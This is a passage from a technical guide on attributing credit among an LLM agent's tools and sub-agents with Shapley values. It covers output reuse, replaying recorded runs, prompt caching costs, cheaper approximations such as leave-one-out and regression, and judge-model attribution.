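Even when a cache supplies every tool output, the model must read the conversation and write a response at each turn. A developer can reuse some of that work too. In a fixed workflow, software can store each agent's output and reuse it when testing other subsets. In less predictable systems, the developer can start a new run partway through a recorded one. Model providers also charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed that same beginning.

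### DAG-Shapley: storing outputs in a fixed workflow

In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate Shapley values for a team of seven LLM agents that trades shares, with the agents rather than tools as the players. Three analysts study the news, share prices and company accounts. They send their reports to three outlook agents, which make the optimistic, pessimistic and neutral cases. A trader reads those cases and decides what to buy or sell. Information only moves forward, so the workflow is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links without loops.

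The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of the returns. The method, DAG-Shapley, works as follows:

1. Find the subsets that can produce a trade. They need the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. There are seven ways to choose one or more of three analysts and seven ways to choose the outlook agents, so 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 subsets qualify.
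2. Give the other 79 subsets a score of zero without running them.
3. Run the agents layer by layer, calling each one once for every distinct input it could receive, and store the outputs.
4. Look up the trader's decisions for each of the 49 subsets, calculate the scores and apply the Shapley formula.

| Layer | Agents | Distinct inputs for each | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
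| Outlook agents | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Trader | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 7 | | 73 |

Running every subset separately would take 448 calls, because each of the seven agents belongs to 64 subsets. Skipping the subsets that can't trade reduces this to 217, and storing the outputs reduces it to 73.

The number of calls still grows exponentially with the width of the layers. If layer i has w_i agents and every layer before the last needs at least one member, the total is

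$$\sum_i w_i\prod_{j<i}\left(2^{w_j}-1\right)$$

| Agents per layer | Subsets | Calls without reuse | Calls with DAG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 128 | 448 | 73 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 2,048 | 11,264 | 1,121 |
| 10, 10, 1 | 2,097,152 | 22,020,096 | 1,056,769 |

The trader has to run once for every subset that can trade, so reusing stored results from upstream agents cannot reduce the total number of runs below the number of those subsets. Each additional analyst or outlook agent roughly doubles that minimum.

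### What DAG-Shapley assumes

Xia and colleagues found that DAG-Shapley gave the same values as the classical calculation in every scenario they tested. The values must match if an agent always gives the same output for the same input and the classical calculation also scores broken subsets as zero.

They set the temperature of their model, GLM-4-Flash, to zero, but the earlier benchmark results showed that this doesn't always make outputs repeatable. The software reuses the news analyst's report in 28 of the 49 subsets, so if that report happens to be poor, the values reflect it more than the analyst's usual work. A developer could average this out by repeating the whole procedure, and ten repetitions would take only 730 calls.

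The zero score is reasonable for a team that makes no trades, but it gives the trader a much larger share of the credit or blame than the other agents. If all 49 working subsets have a Sharpe ratio of 1, the trader's Shapley value is 0.643 and each of the other six agents gets 0.060. If the ratio is −1 instead, the trader gets −0.643. HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest value, so after a bad week it would tend to pick the trader even if the analysts were at fault.

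The trading results don't settle whether the Shapley values are useful. With prompt rewriting, the team had higher returns for all four shares in both three-month test periods. For Meta in late 2024, the return was 13.72%, compared with 4.44% without rewriting. But the experiment didn't test rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the improvement may come from the rewriting itself rather than from choosing the right agent.

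### Why an orchestrator has no fixed graph

An orchestrator may search, calculate and then search again, and it may take different steps when a tool is missing. The developer therefore can't draw the graph in advance.

Even with a graph, there would be little worth storing, because the menu is part of the orchestrator's input from the first turn. Three tools have eight possible menus, so the first model call has eight different inputs, and a lookup by input would never find a match between subsets. Only the tool calls can match, and a tool-output cache can reuse their results.

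DAG-Shapley suits a system in which ordinary code always runs the same tools in the same order, such as a program that retrieves documents, translates them and asks a model for an answer. Such a system never gives the model a menu of tools. The developer should still check which subsets of tools should score zero, because the model may answer some questions correctly without the documents.

### Replaying a recorded run

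*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of reuse that doesn't need a fixed graph. Its example team has a planner, a database agent and an analyst. To score the team without one of them, the software replays the recorded conversation up to that agent's first message. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing agent does nothing or gives a standard output. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

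For tools, the software would replay the run up to the first call to a missing tool. Suppose that the agent with web search (W), an encyclopedia (K) and a calculator (C) takes ten turns with its full menu. It first calls web search in turn 1 and the calculator in turn 6, and never opens the encyclopedia. If every run takes ten turns, replay saves the following:

| Subset | Turns replayed | New turns |
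|---|---|---|
| WKC (the recorded run) | 0 | 10 |
| WC | 10 | 0 |
| W and WK | 5 each | 5 each |
| None, K, C and KC | 0 | 10 each |

The eight subsets take 60 new turns instead of 80. On a ten-tool menu with the same recorded run, the saving would be about 37%. If the agent calls a tool in its first turn, the saving can't be much more than half, because half of all subsets lack that tool and have to start from the beginning.

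The saving in money is smaller because the later turns cost more. For the subset WK, turns 6 to 10 contain 69% of the run's input tokens. The software must also restore the files and databases to their state at the end of turn 5.

Replay can give more accurate values than crediting stored outputs, because an agent that starts again without web search can use the encyclopedia instead. With the success rates from the earlier example, replay gives all three tools their correct Shapley values, whereas crediting stored outputs gives the encyclopedia a value of zero.

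### When replay gives the wrong score

Replay assumes that the missing tool's description did not influence the turns before the tool's first call. An agent that has a calculator may search for the populations of two countries, planning to divide one by the other. Without a calculator, it might have searched for a page that already gives the ratio. Replay keeps the original search, so the calculator looks more necessary than it is.

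The error is worst for a tool that does harm without being called, like the useless tool in Paturi and colleagues' experiment. Whenever the model hadn't called that tool, replaying the run without it would give the same answer, so the tool would appear to have no effect.

Choosing which runs to record can also bias the values. Yang and colleagues apply their Shapley calculation only to successful runs, since they want to divide the credit for a success. Suppose an agent always calls its only tool in its first turn, and succeeds half the time with or without it. The recorded successes score 1 and the new runs without the tool average 0.5, so the tool gets a value of 0.5 instead of zero. Yang and colleagues suggest reusing the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, but this may not help much because the same seed can lead to different text once the prompt has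 changed. A developer comparing tools can avoid this bias by recording failures as well as successes.

Some providers now restrict replay. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer Claude models accept their own recorded reasoning only if the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. If any of these change, the request fails unless the developer chooses to have the reasoning dropped. Anthropic introduced the check to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

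Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced a test feature in July 2026 that lets developers work around this by withdrawing a tool partway through a conversation without editing what came before. This works well for replay, though the model may still be able to read the withdrawn tool's definition earlier in the prompt.

### How prompt caching works

Before a language model writes anything, it calculates a set of internal numbers for each token in the prompt. Those numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have the same numbers up to the first token where they differ. A provider can store these numbers and reuse them.

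With prompt caching, unlike replay, the model still generates a new response each time, according to OpenAI. Repeated runs therefore remain separate measurements.

Caching works well within a single run because the menu stays the same and each turn adds text to the end of the conversation, so the provider can reuse its work on everything before that. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of 1.25 times the normal input price for storing text for five minutes. Reading the stored text costs 2.5% of the normal price on Fable 5.2, 5% on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% on Haiku 5.5.

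In the earlier ten-turn example, the agent sends 102,500 input tokens. With caching, 17,000 of them are new text written to the cache, and the other 85,500 are read from it. The table includes output tokens and the four web searches.

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.98 | $0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.51 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
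| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 | $0.04 |

The 448 runs needed for precise values in the three-tool example would cost about $155 on Fable 5.2 instead of $440. This assumes no tool call takes longer than five minutes, after which the stored text may expire. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price, and OpenAI's current models store text for at least 30 minutes by default.

Measured savings are similar. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on research questions that required web searches, with 40 runs for each model and setting. Caching reduced costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 41% to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o at best. The prompts began with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, which favours caching, and the researchers cached these before the measured runs. The wait for the model's first token fell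 by only 6% to 31%.

### What a changed menu does to the cache

Tool definitions come first in Anthropic's prompts, followed by the system prompt and the conversation. OpenAI puts only a hidden message of its own before them. If a developer removes the first tool, the model has to process every later tool definition again, even though their text is the same, because the text before them has changed.

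The position of the change therefore matters. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, used this to speed up leave-one-out scores for passages of text in a prompt. When they removed the fifth passage, they could reuse the stored work on the first four. Averaged over all passages, this should save about half of the computation, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast. (The complete system was more than 300 times as fast, but it also used approximations such as smaller models.)

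Storing the model's computation for only the full prompt helps less with Shapley values. A prompt with a random subset of the tools matches the full prompt only up to the first missing tool. Since each tool is missing half the time, the match covers about one tool definition on average, however long the menu is.

Subsets can also share definitions with each other. Suppose the developer always lists ten tools in the same order, from A to J. The menu A, C, F begins with the menu A, C, which is another of the subsets to test. If the software has already run A, C and stored its definitions, it only needs to process F. The same is true of every subset, so enumerating all 1,024 takes about 1,023 new definitions instead of 5,120. (The real number is slightly higher, because Anthropic doesn't store prompts shorter than 512 tokens.)

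To reuse computation on Claude, the developer has to mark the last tool in each menu as a breakpoint, so that Anthropic stores everything up to that point. The tools must also stay in a fixed order, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) achieves by sorting them by name. When tools are added in a random order, always putting the newest one at the end of the menu would save as much computation, but each tool's measured contribution would then include any disadvantage of being listed last.

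Sharing tool definitions between menus saves little when the definitions are short. On Sonnet 5.5, enumerating ten tools with 500-token definitions costs $302 without caching and $127 with caching inside each run. Sharing the definitions between menus lowers the $127 only to about $122.

Reusing the cache between runs saves more when the tool definitions are long. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent moving a file is offered 32 tools and needs three, and the other 29 take up most of the stored prompt. With the earlier 58-tool menu of 55,000 tokens, a ten-turn run on Fable 5.2 costs $0.98 with caching, including $0.55 to store the definitions. A second run with the same menu can read them from the cache and costs about $0.44.

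The simplest way to get this saving is to finish all the tasks for one menu before moving to the next. The developer puts a breakpoint after the tool definitions, before anything that differs between tasks. The cached text becomes available only when the first response begins, so one run should start slightly before the others. On Claude, but not on OpenAI's models, tokens read from the cache don't count towards the limit on how much a customer can send, which helps when hundreds of runs take place at once.

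In OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, the software checks for stored text only at certain points in the messages, all of which come after the tool list. Runs whose menus share their first nine tools and differ in the tenth therefore can't reuse each other's computation, so putting the new tool at the end of the list doesn't help. OpenAI does let developers add tools later in the conversation, which keeps the text before them reusable, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature. An experiment that uses this should add every tool under test the same way, since a model might treat a tool introduced in a message differently from one on the original list.

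Changing the menu during a run adds computation, because the model must reprocess the conversation so far after each change. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, the cache hit rate over a 30-turn session was 84% when a stable summary of the tools came first and 22% when the full list kept changing. Much of that evaluation is simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents. Shapley experiments avoid this extra computation as long as each run keeps the same menu throughout.

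### Blocking calls instead of removing tools

OpenAI recommends keeping all the tool definitions in the prompt and using its allowed-tools setting to control which ones the model may call. The prompt then begins the same way for every subset, so the cache works across the whole experiment. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* describes a partial equivalent, in which changing the setting that controls whether the model may call tools preserves the cached definitions and system prompt but not the cached conversation.

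Blocking calls to a tool leaves its description in the prompt, so the Shapley values miss any effect the description has. A useless tool tested by Paturi and colleagues lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 76 percentage points, which gives it a Shapley value of −0.76 if the developer removes tools from the prompt instead of blocking them. Most of the harm occurred when the model didn't call the tool, so accuracy might stay low even if the tool is blocked. Its Shapley value would then be near zero, and a developer might leave it on the menu.

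Blocking tools instead of removing them also changes what the Shapley values add up to. If the developer removes tools, the values add up to the gain over an agent with an empty menu, but if the developer blocks them, the comparison is with an agent that can read about all the tools and use none. That agent may do worse than one with an empty menu, for example if it plans around a tool it can't call.

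For a small menu, blocking absent tools instead of removing them rarely saves enough to justify the change. With ten tools on GPT-6.2 Sol, an average run costs about 12.4 cents with removal and 11.6 cents with blocking. Blocking requires every run to include all ten definitions, which offsets part of the saving. With the 58-tool menu on GPT-6.2 Astra, blocking lowers the average cost from about $0.72 to $0.54.

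Blocking is the right test for a developer who plans to keep every definition in the deployed prompt and restrict which tools each user may call. A developer deciding which definitions to delete has to delete them in the experiment too.

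## Cheaper scores and how far they can be trusted

Sampling, grouping and caching reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. A developer can also settle for a simpler score. The table compares the options for one task and a menu of 20 tools, with one run per subset.

| Score | Runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | None beyond normal use | Includes calls that didn't help |
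| Single-tool score | 21 | Gives nothing to tools that only work together |
| Leave-one-out score | 21 | Gives nothing to tools that can replace each other |
| Average of single-tool and leave-one-out scores | 42 | Can be wrong when three or more tools interact |
| Additive regression | About 40 to 60 | Depends on which subsets are in the sample |
| A language model judging a recorded run | 1, plus the judge's calls | No information about what the agent would have done without a tool |
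| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | Cost |

### Counting calls

Counting tool calls takes no extra computation, but a high count can mean that a tool is useful, that the model calls it by default, or that the agent is stuck. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 750 tasks that most models can solve without tools, and it made 1,482 tool calls.

An agent can call a tool many times because it is stuck, as happened with the database agent that Khoeurn and colleagues studied. With the tool that translates questions into database code, a Qwen model hit its limit of 20 calls on an average of 49 out of 197 tasks. With the simple lookup in its place, the model hit the limit on fewer than five. A developer who ranked tools by call count would have kept the translator, even though the model solved more tasks with the lookup.

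### When effects add up

The other scores in the table are meant to measure what a tool adds. When each tool adds the same amount whatever else is on the menu, the single-tool score, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are equal, and a regression that assumes additive effects gives the same number. For example, if an agent gets 10% of questions right without tools, search adds 30 percentage points and a calculator adds 20, then the agent gets 60% right with both, and each of these scores is 0.30 for search and 0.20 for the calculator.

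If a tool's single-tool and leave-one-out scores differ by more than chance would explain, the tools' effects don't add up. But the two scores can also agree when the effects don't add up. In the earlier example of an agent that needs any three of its four tools, both scores are zero for every tool, while each Shapley value is 0.25.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a group of tools raises the score by 0.60. If the tools are substitutes, any one of them is enough. If they are complements, the agent needs all of them. Each tool in the group then gets the following:

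| Group | Single-tool | Leave-one-out | Additive regression, all subsets weighted equally | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 substitutes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 complements | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 substitutes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 5 complements | 0 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If all subsets are weighted equally, the regression gives the Banzhaf value, which is too low for five tools that can substitute for each other. Each one matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in an average of one in 16 random subsets. KernelSHAP's weights correct this, but only if the sample contains enough very small and very large subsets.

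Call counts can fail with substitutes too, because the agent may make all its calls to one of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that single-tool scores can fail badly when tools complement each other. One method they tested, beam search, starts with an empty menu and adds tools as long as accuracy rises. Most of their synthetic tasks need a chain of two or three tools, such as a table lookup followed by a calculation, so no single tool raises accuracy. With Gemma 4 12B, the search stopped at the empty menu for eight of the ten task types. The model answered 30.0% of questions correctly with the menus from beam search, compared with 86.7% with the full menu and 91.4% with menus chosen by their leave-one-out method.

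Averaging a tool's single-tool and leave-one-out scores helps. If tools interact only in pairs, the average is exactly the Shapley value, for the same reason that averaging over an order and its reverse is exact. If three tools interact jointly, the average is only an approximation. In the earlier example with web search, an encyclopedia and a calculator, the averages are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, while the Shapley values are 0.233, 0.233 and 0.333. The averages are too low for all three tools, but no useful tool gets zero.

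### Removing several tools at once

A leave-one-out score predicts what happens when a developer deletes one tool. If the developer deletes several, adding up their scores may give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on this error. Let β be the most that one tool's presence can change another's marginal contribution. Deleting the first tool has exactly the predicted effect. The prediction for the second can be wrong by β because one tool is already missing, the prediction for the third by 2β, and so on. For r deleted tools, the total error is at most

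$$\frac{r(r-1)}{2}\,\beta$$

In the three-tool example, the predicted loss from deleting both search tools is zero, but the real loss is 0.80. Here β is 0.80 and r is 2, so the error equals the limit.

The limit grows quickly. Cutting a menu from 15 tools to 5 raises it to 45β, so the prediction could be wrong by 0.90 even if β is only 0.02. This is the worst case, and the method did much better in the experiments. But a developer who cuts a menu using leave-one-out scores should rerun the agent with the shorter menu before adopting that menu.

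### The effect of random noise

A score that needs only 21 menus can still take thousands of runs. When Khoeurn and colleagues repeated their tests with the same menu, about one task in five changed between success and failure from one run to the next. A leave-one-out difference of a few points may therefore be due to chance if each task was run only once. There will also be many ties when there are very few tasks, such as SkillShapley's three.

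Suppose a developer wants a standard error of 0.05 for the score of each of 20 tools, and about half the runs pass with every menu. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two averages, and each average needs 200 runs. The full menu and the 20 menus that each omit one tool therefore take 4,200 runs, or $420 at $0.10 each. Running the full menu more often than the others reduces the total to about 3,000 runs.

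Regression on random subsets of the menu is much cheaper. If the tools' effects are additive, about 400 runs give the same standard error for $40. Otherwise, the regression estimates each tool's average effect across random menus, which may differ greatly from the effect of deleting that tool from the full menu.

### How additive are agents?

The experiment in *More Is Not Always Better* provides a direct test because it scored all 32 subsets of five agent components, each a block of instructions in the prompt. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article). The study ran more than 32,000 evaluations with five models.

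The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The Shapley values in the table come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from its 32 published scores.

| Component | Shapley | Additive regression | Single-component | Leave-one-out | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
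| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.019 | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.008 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.033 | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.020 |

Every method ranks tool use first by a wide margin. The regression and the average also rank all five components in the same order as the Shapley values, and the average needs only 12 of the 32 scores. Single-component scores make memory look helpful, and leave-one-out scores make planning look almost harmless.

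The smaller differences are unreliable, however. Each score comes from 100 questions, and when the researcher repeated the test of tool use alone ten times, the scores averaged 0.233, with a standard deviation of 0.039. That average is well below the 0.284 that tool use alone scored in the original set of 32.

The additive model fits these scores well. Its R², the share of the variation between scores that it explains, is 0.916. When it predicts each score from the other 31, its R² is 0.872. A model with an extra term for each pair of components fits slightly better, at 0.937, but predicts worse, at 0.748. The paper concludes that developers can assess components independently.

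That conclusion is too strong. Tool use alone explains 86% of the variation, because the scores average 0.204 with it and 0.043 without it. The other four components explain only about two fifths of what remains. With Llama 3.1 70B, tool use explains more than 97% of the variation. One large effect can produce a high R² even if the other components interact. The pairwise model's poor predictions don't rule out interactions either, because that model has to estimate 16 numbers from 32 noisy scores.

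Part of the effect attributed to tool use comes from the instructions for submitting a final answer. The tool-use component included these instructions, so an agent without it lacked both the search tools and the normal way to answer.

The paper also reports a result that is consistent with additivity, though it looks like evidence against it. If components had diminishing returns, each would add less to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Across all 325 possible comparisons of this kind, the component added more to the larger set in 183, or 56%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 66%, so the rate could easily be 50%, which is what one would expect if the effects were additive and chance decided which of two equal contributions came out larger.

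Some of the reversals are large. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. None of the 20 largest reversals is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest interaction in the data, among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, is 0.175. Replacing the four scores that include tool use with their ten-run averages reduces this interaction to about 0.09.

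The simple scores worked reasonably well here for choosing components. On HotpotQA, keeping only the components with positive Shapley values leaves tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Over ten repetitions, the agent with those three scored 0.220, compared with 0.177 for all five components and 0.233 for tool use alone. The difference between 0.220 and 0.233 isn't significant. On GSM8K, the same rule drops only planning and raises accuracy from 0.240 to 0.420, close to the best subset's 0.430.

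The paper's own scores contradict its reason for warning against adding components one at a time, which is that this method would stop at tool use alone on GSM8K. Adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy from 0.220 to 0.330, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.430, the best result.

These results don't show how individual tools interact, because the experiment treated tool use as a single component, which included a search tool and a keyword lookup tool. Two interchangeable tools would produce the same results as one. The components may also matter less in newer models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the other four components to tool use raised the score by only 0.002.

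### Having a language model judge the run

A language model can read the record of a single run and estimate how much each participant contributed. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested two ways of doing this for teams of agents, not tools. The simpler way is to ask a judge model for each agent's share of the credit. Their own method, SLIC, breaks the problem into smaller steps:

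1. Start from the list of points used to grade the answer, such as 10 points for the right diagnosis.
2. For each point, have a language model trace the relevant statement back through the agents' messages.
3. Write down which agents were enough to produce it, for example "A and B together, or C alone".
4. Calculate Shapley values from these conditions without running any agent again.

In this example, C gets 6.67 of the 10 points, and A and B get 1.67 each. Leave-one-out would give all three agents zero, because when any one is removed, the other two still reach the diagnosis.

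Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on each question independently, and the system combined their answers. Kendall's tau measures rank agreement and is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The error is the sum of the three agents' errors, in grading points.

| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Error as a share of total credit | Model calls per question |
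|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 71% | 54.8 |
| Judge model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 61% | 13.7 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.61 | 31% | 13.7 |

SLIC was clearly the best of the three methods, though its errors still added up to almost a third of the total credit. That share comes from a separate test with duplicated agents, where leave-one-out gave every agent zero and so had an error equal to the total credit, 21.18 points. With four agents, SLIC had a smaller lead over the judge model, with an error of 5.7 points against 7.5.

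The agents evidently often covered the same points, which made them substitutes for one another. Jiang and colleagues describe the agents' contributions as free of interactions, but in that case leave-one-out would have matched the Shapley values exactly, and its error was large.

SLIC sometimes missed substitutes too. In one case, two agents recognised the likely cause of a patient's skin ulcers, but SLIC credited only one. In another, all three agents failed to advise against an unproven treatment, and SLIC assigned the whole penalty to the one whose wording was most noticeable. Overall, it worked out the right combination of agents for 150 of 175 grading points.

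The test was also easier than real use would be, because Jiang and colleagues left out grading points on which the judge gave different verdicts when asked again. In a sample of 206 points, 22% had a split vote for at least one subset of agents.

The tracing step was tested by deleting the statements that SLIC had identified as the source of a later one and running the later agent again. In 149 of 160 cases, the later statement usually disappeared. Most of the sources SLIC finds are therefore real, but this test doesn't measure how many SLIC misses.

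In more complex workflows, where agents build on each other's messages, SLIC's rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.81 with the losses from removing each agent, but the amounts could still differ greatly. In a medical safety workflow, the agent that recommended the next step got 22% of SLIC's credit, but removing it caused 78% of the total loss from removing the agents one by one.

If applied to tools, SLIC would have the same main weakness as crediting stored outputs. A tool that the agent never called would get a score of zero because it leaves no statements to trace.

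### Reading the model's internal state

Before a model writes its answer, its internal state contains information about whether it needs a tool. To measure this, Sun and colleagues had six models answer questions without tools and recorded which answers were wrong. They then trained a simple classifier on 900 questions to predict these failures from each model's internal state, and tested it on 2,250 others.

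Given one question that the model failed without tools and one that it didn't, the classifier rated the failed question as more likely to need a tool 89% to 96% of the time. It was least accurate on questions of medium difficulty, scoring as low as 83% for the smallest model. The correct labels came from runs without tools, so the classifier was tested against actual ablation. However, it predicts the effect of removing all the tools, not the contribution of each one. It also doesn't predict whether the model would succeed with a tool, which is needed to calculate a marginal contribution.

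In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's internal states to predict which tool a request needs. They compared the predictions with a dataset's labels instead of removing tools, so the results don't show what any tool contributes. A separate program identified the labelled tool about as well using only the request's text.

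Methods that use a model's internal state or probabilities don't work directly with most commercial models, because providers reveal little of either. An alternative is to rank the tools with an open model and use that ranking for another model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three open models by keeping the full descriptions of only the 16 highest-ranked tools and shortening the rest. In five of the six pairings of different models, using the other model's ranking raised accuracy by 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points over full descriptions for every tool, and in the sixth accuracy didn't change. They didn't test it on a commercial model, and all the tools stayed on the menu, so the results don't show that another model's ranking is safe for deciding which tools to delete.

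## Choosing accuracy and cost in a deployed system

How much a developer should spend on Shapley values depends on what the values are for. Horovicz suggests several uses for AgentSHAP, including helping users judge how far to trust an answer, debugging errors and pruning tools. These need different levels of accuracy:

| Use | What the developer needs | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one answer to a user | The one or two most important tools | Seconds |
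| Auditing a failure | The tool that did the most harm | Hours or days |
| Deciding which tools to keep | A ranking, especially of the weakest tools | Days or weeks |

None of the three uses needs exact Shapley values. Dividing payments among the tools' suppliers would come closest to needing them, because every error would cost one of the suppliers money.

### Explaining an answer while the user waits

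A developer who uses random orders can choose all the subsets in advance and run them at the same time, but the explanation still takes as long as the slowest run. For the coding agent that Zheng and colleagues timed, the median run took 8.1 minutes. Horovicz acknowledges that real-time explanations "remain challenging".

When a user asks where an answer came from, crediting the stored tool outputs is fast enough, and doing so cost $0.42 in the earlier example. This method ignores other tools the agent could have used, but the user probably doesn't care about those. The explanation should say that the answer relied on web search results, not that the agent needed web search.

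### What explanations add to the bill

Some developers will want to explain a sample of requests by rerunning the agent. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and handles 100,000 requests a day at $0.10 each, or $10,000 a day. Sampling 20 random orders of the tools takes 20 × 19 + 2 = 382 runs, so explaining one request costs $38.20.

| Method | Requests explained | Extra runs | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
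| 20 random orders | 1 in 1,000 | 38% | $3,820 |
| 20 random orders | 1 in 10,000 | 4% | $382 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | $210 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | $21 |

The percentages stay the same if runs cost more. The earlier ten-turn example on Fable 5.2 with prompt caching costs $0.35 a run, and at that price one explanation costs $134. Exact values for a single request would cost about $105,000, as much as ten days of normal traffic.

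If each run has a 50% chance of passing, twenty orders give each tool's estimated Shapley value a standard error of 0.16 from noise alone. That is precise enough to identify a tool responsible for most of the result, but not to rank the others.

### Auditing a failure

An audit should first check whether the failure repeats. The developer runs the same request ten times with the full menu, which costs $1. If most of those runs succeed, the original failure was largely due to chance, and removing tools won't explain much.

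If all ten fail, the developer next removes each tool in turn and runs the agent five times without it. For 20 tools this takes 100 runs, or $10. If a harmful tool is the cause and the agent succeeds 80% of the time without it, the chance that all five runs without it fail is 0.03%. A few runs may succeed by luck, so the developer should repeat the test for any tool whose removal seems to help.

Leave-one-out will miss the cause if two tools do the same harm, like the two misleading memories described earlier. The developer then needs to test other subsets, but only to find the worst tool. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, designed a method for finding the k players with the highest values, which also finds the lowest if the developer reverses the sign of the scores. Each round works as follows:

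1. Pick a subset size at random, then a random subset of that size, and score it.
2. Change one tool at a time, removing each tool that is in the subset and adding each one that isn't.
3. Record each tool's marginal contribution.

With 20 tools, a round takes 21 runs. Every tool joins or leaves the same subset, which makes their contributions easier to compare. One version of the method gives more runs to the tools that are hardest to place inside or outside the top k.

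Kolpaczki and colleagues found that the best method for estimating all the Shapley values isn't always the best for finding the top few. The earlier comparison of sampling methods by average error is therefore not a reliable guide for an audit.

A problem specific to this method is that a lucky success in the first run of a round makes every tool in the subset look better and every tool outside it look worse. An agent developer should repeat that first run several times and average the results.

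### Averaging over requests

A developer choosing a menu cares about average performance, which doesn't require a precise explanation of any single request. Let v_r(S) be the score on request r. Because Shapley values are additive, a tool's value for the average score is an average over both requests and orders:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[v_r(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v_r(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

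The developer can estimate both averages at once by repeatedly drawing a new request and a new order at random and adding the tools in that order.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced this approach as SAGE, with the inputs of a predictive model as the players. SAGE needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining each example separately and averaging the results.

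For an agent with 20 tools, 200 orders take 4,200 runs and cost $420. If the developer uses all 200 orders on one request that succeeds half the time, the standard error of a tool's Shapley value is about 0.05. If the developer instead uses one order on each of 200 requests, the estimate of the tool's average value across all traffic is similarly or more precise, because many requests nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. If one result in five changes between repeated runs, as Khoeurn and colleagues found, the standard error of that average would be about 0.03 for a tool with little effect. Using 200 orders to explain each of the 200 requests would cost $84,000.

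Pooling also works with the $40 regression on random subsets described earlier, because each run can use a different request.

Covert and colleagues also propose stopping sampling when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest values. A 1% threshold is too strict for agents. If the gap is 0.30 and one task in five changes between runs, sampling enough random orders to reach 1% would cost about $47,000, while reaching 10% would cost about $470.

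Live requests rarely come with a correct answer, so someone has to write answers for the sampled requests or let a judge model score the results. The reruns also need stand-ins for any tools with side effects.

### What the average hides

Suppose one request in 200 is for a refund, and only one tool can issue refunds. The tool is indispensable for those requests, but its average value is at most 0.005. A random sample of 200 requests has a 37% chance of including no refund requests, which would make the tool look useless.

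The solution is to sample each type of request separately. Sampling twenty refund requests, with one tool ordering each, costs $42, and a tool that always determines whether a refund request succeeds would stand out. The developer can still calculate the overall average by weighting each type's average by its share of traffic.

An average can also hide opposite effects. A tool with a value of 0.20 on half of all requests and −0.20 on the other half averages zero, but the developer should offer it for the first half only. Averaging absolute values would reveal such a tool, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) lists several methods that average this way. But absolute values are misleading when the estimates are noisy, because random errors no longer cancel. If the developer estimated the values for each request from twenty orders, a useless tool would get an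 average absolute value of about 0.13.

### Deciding which tools to keep

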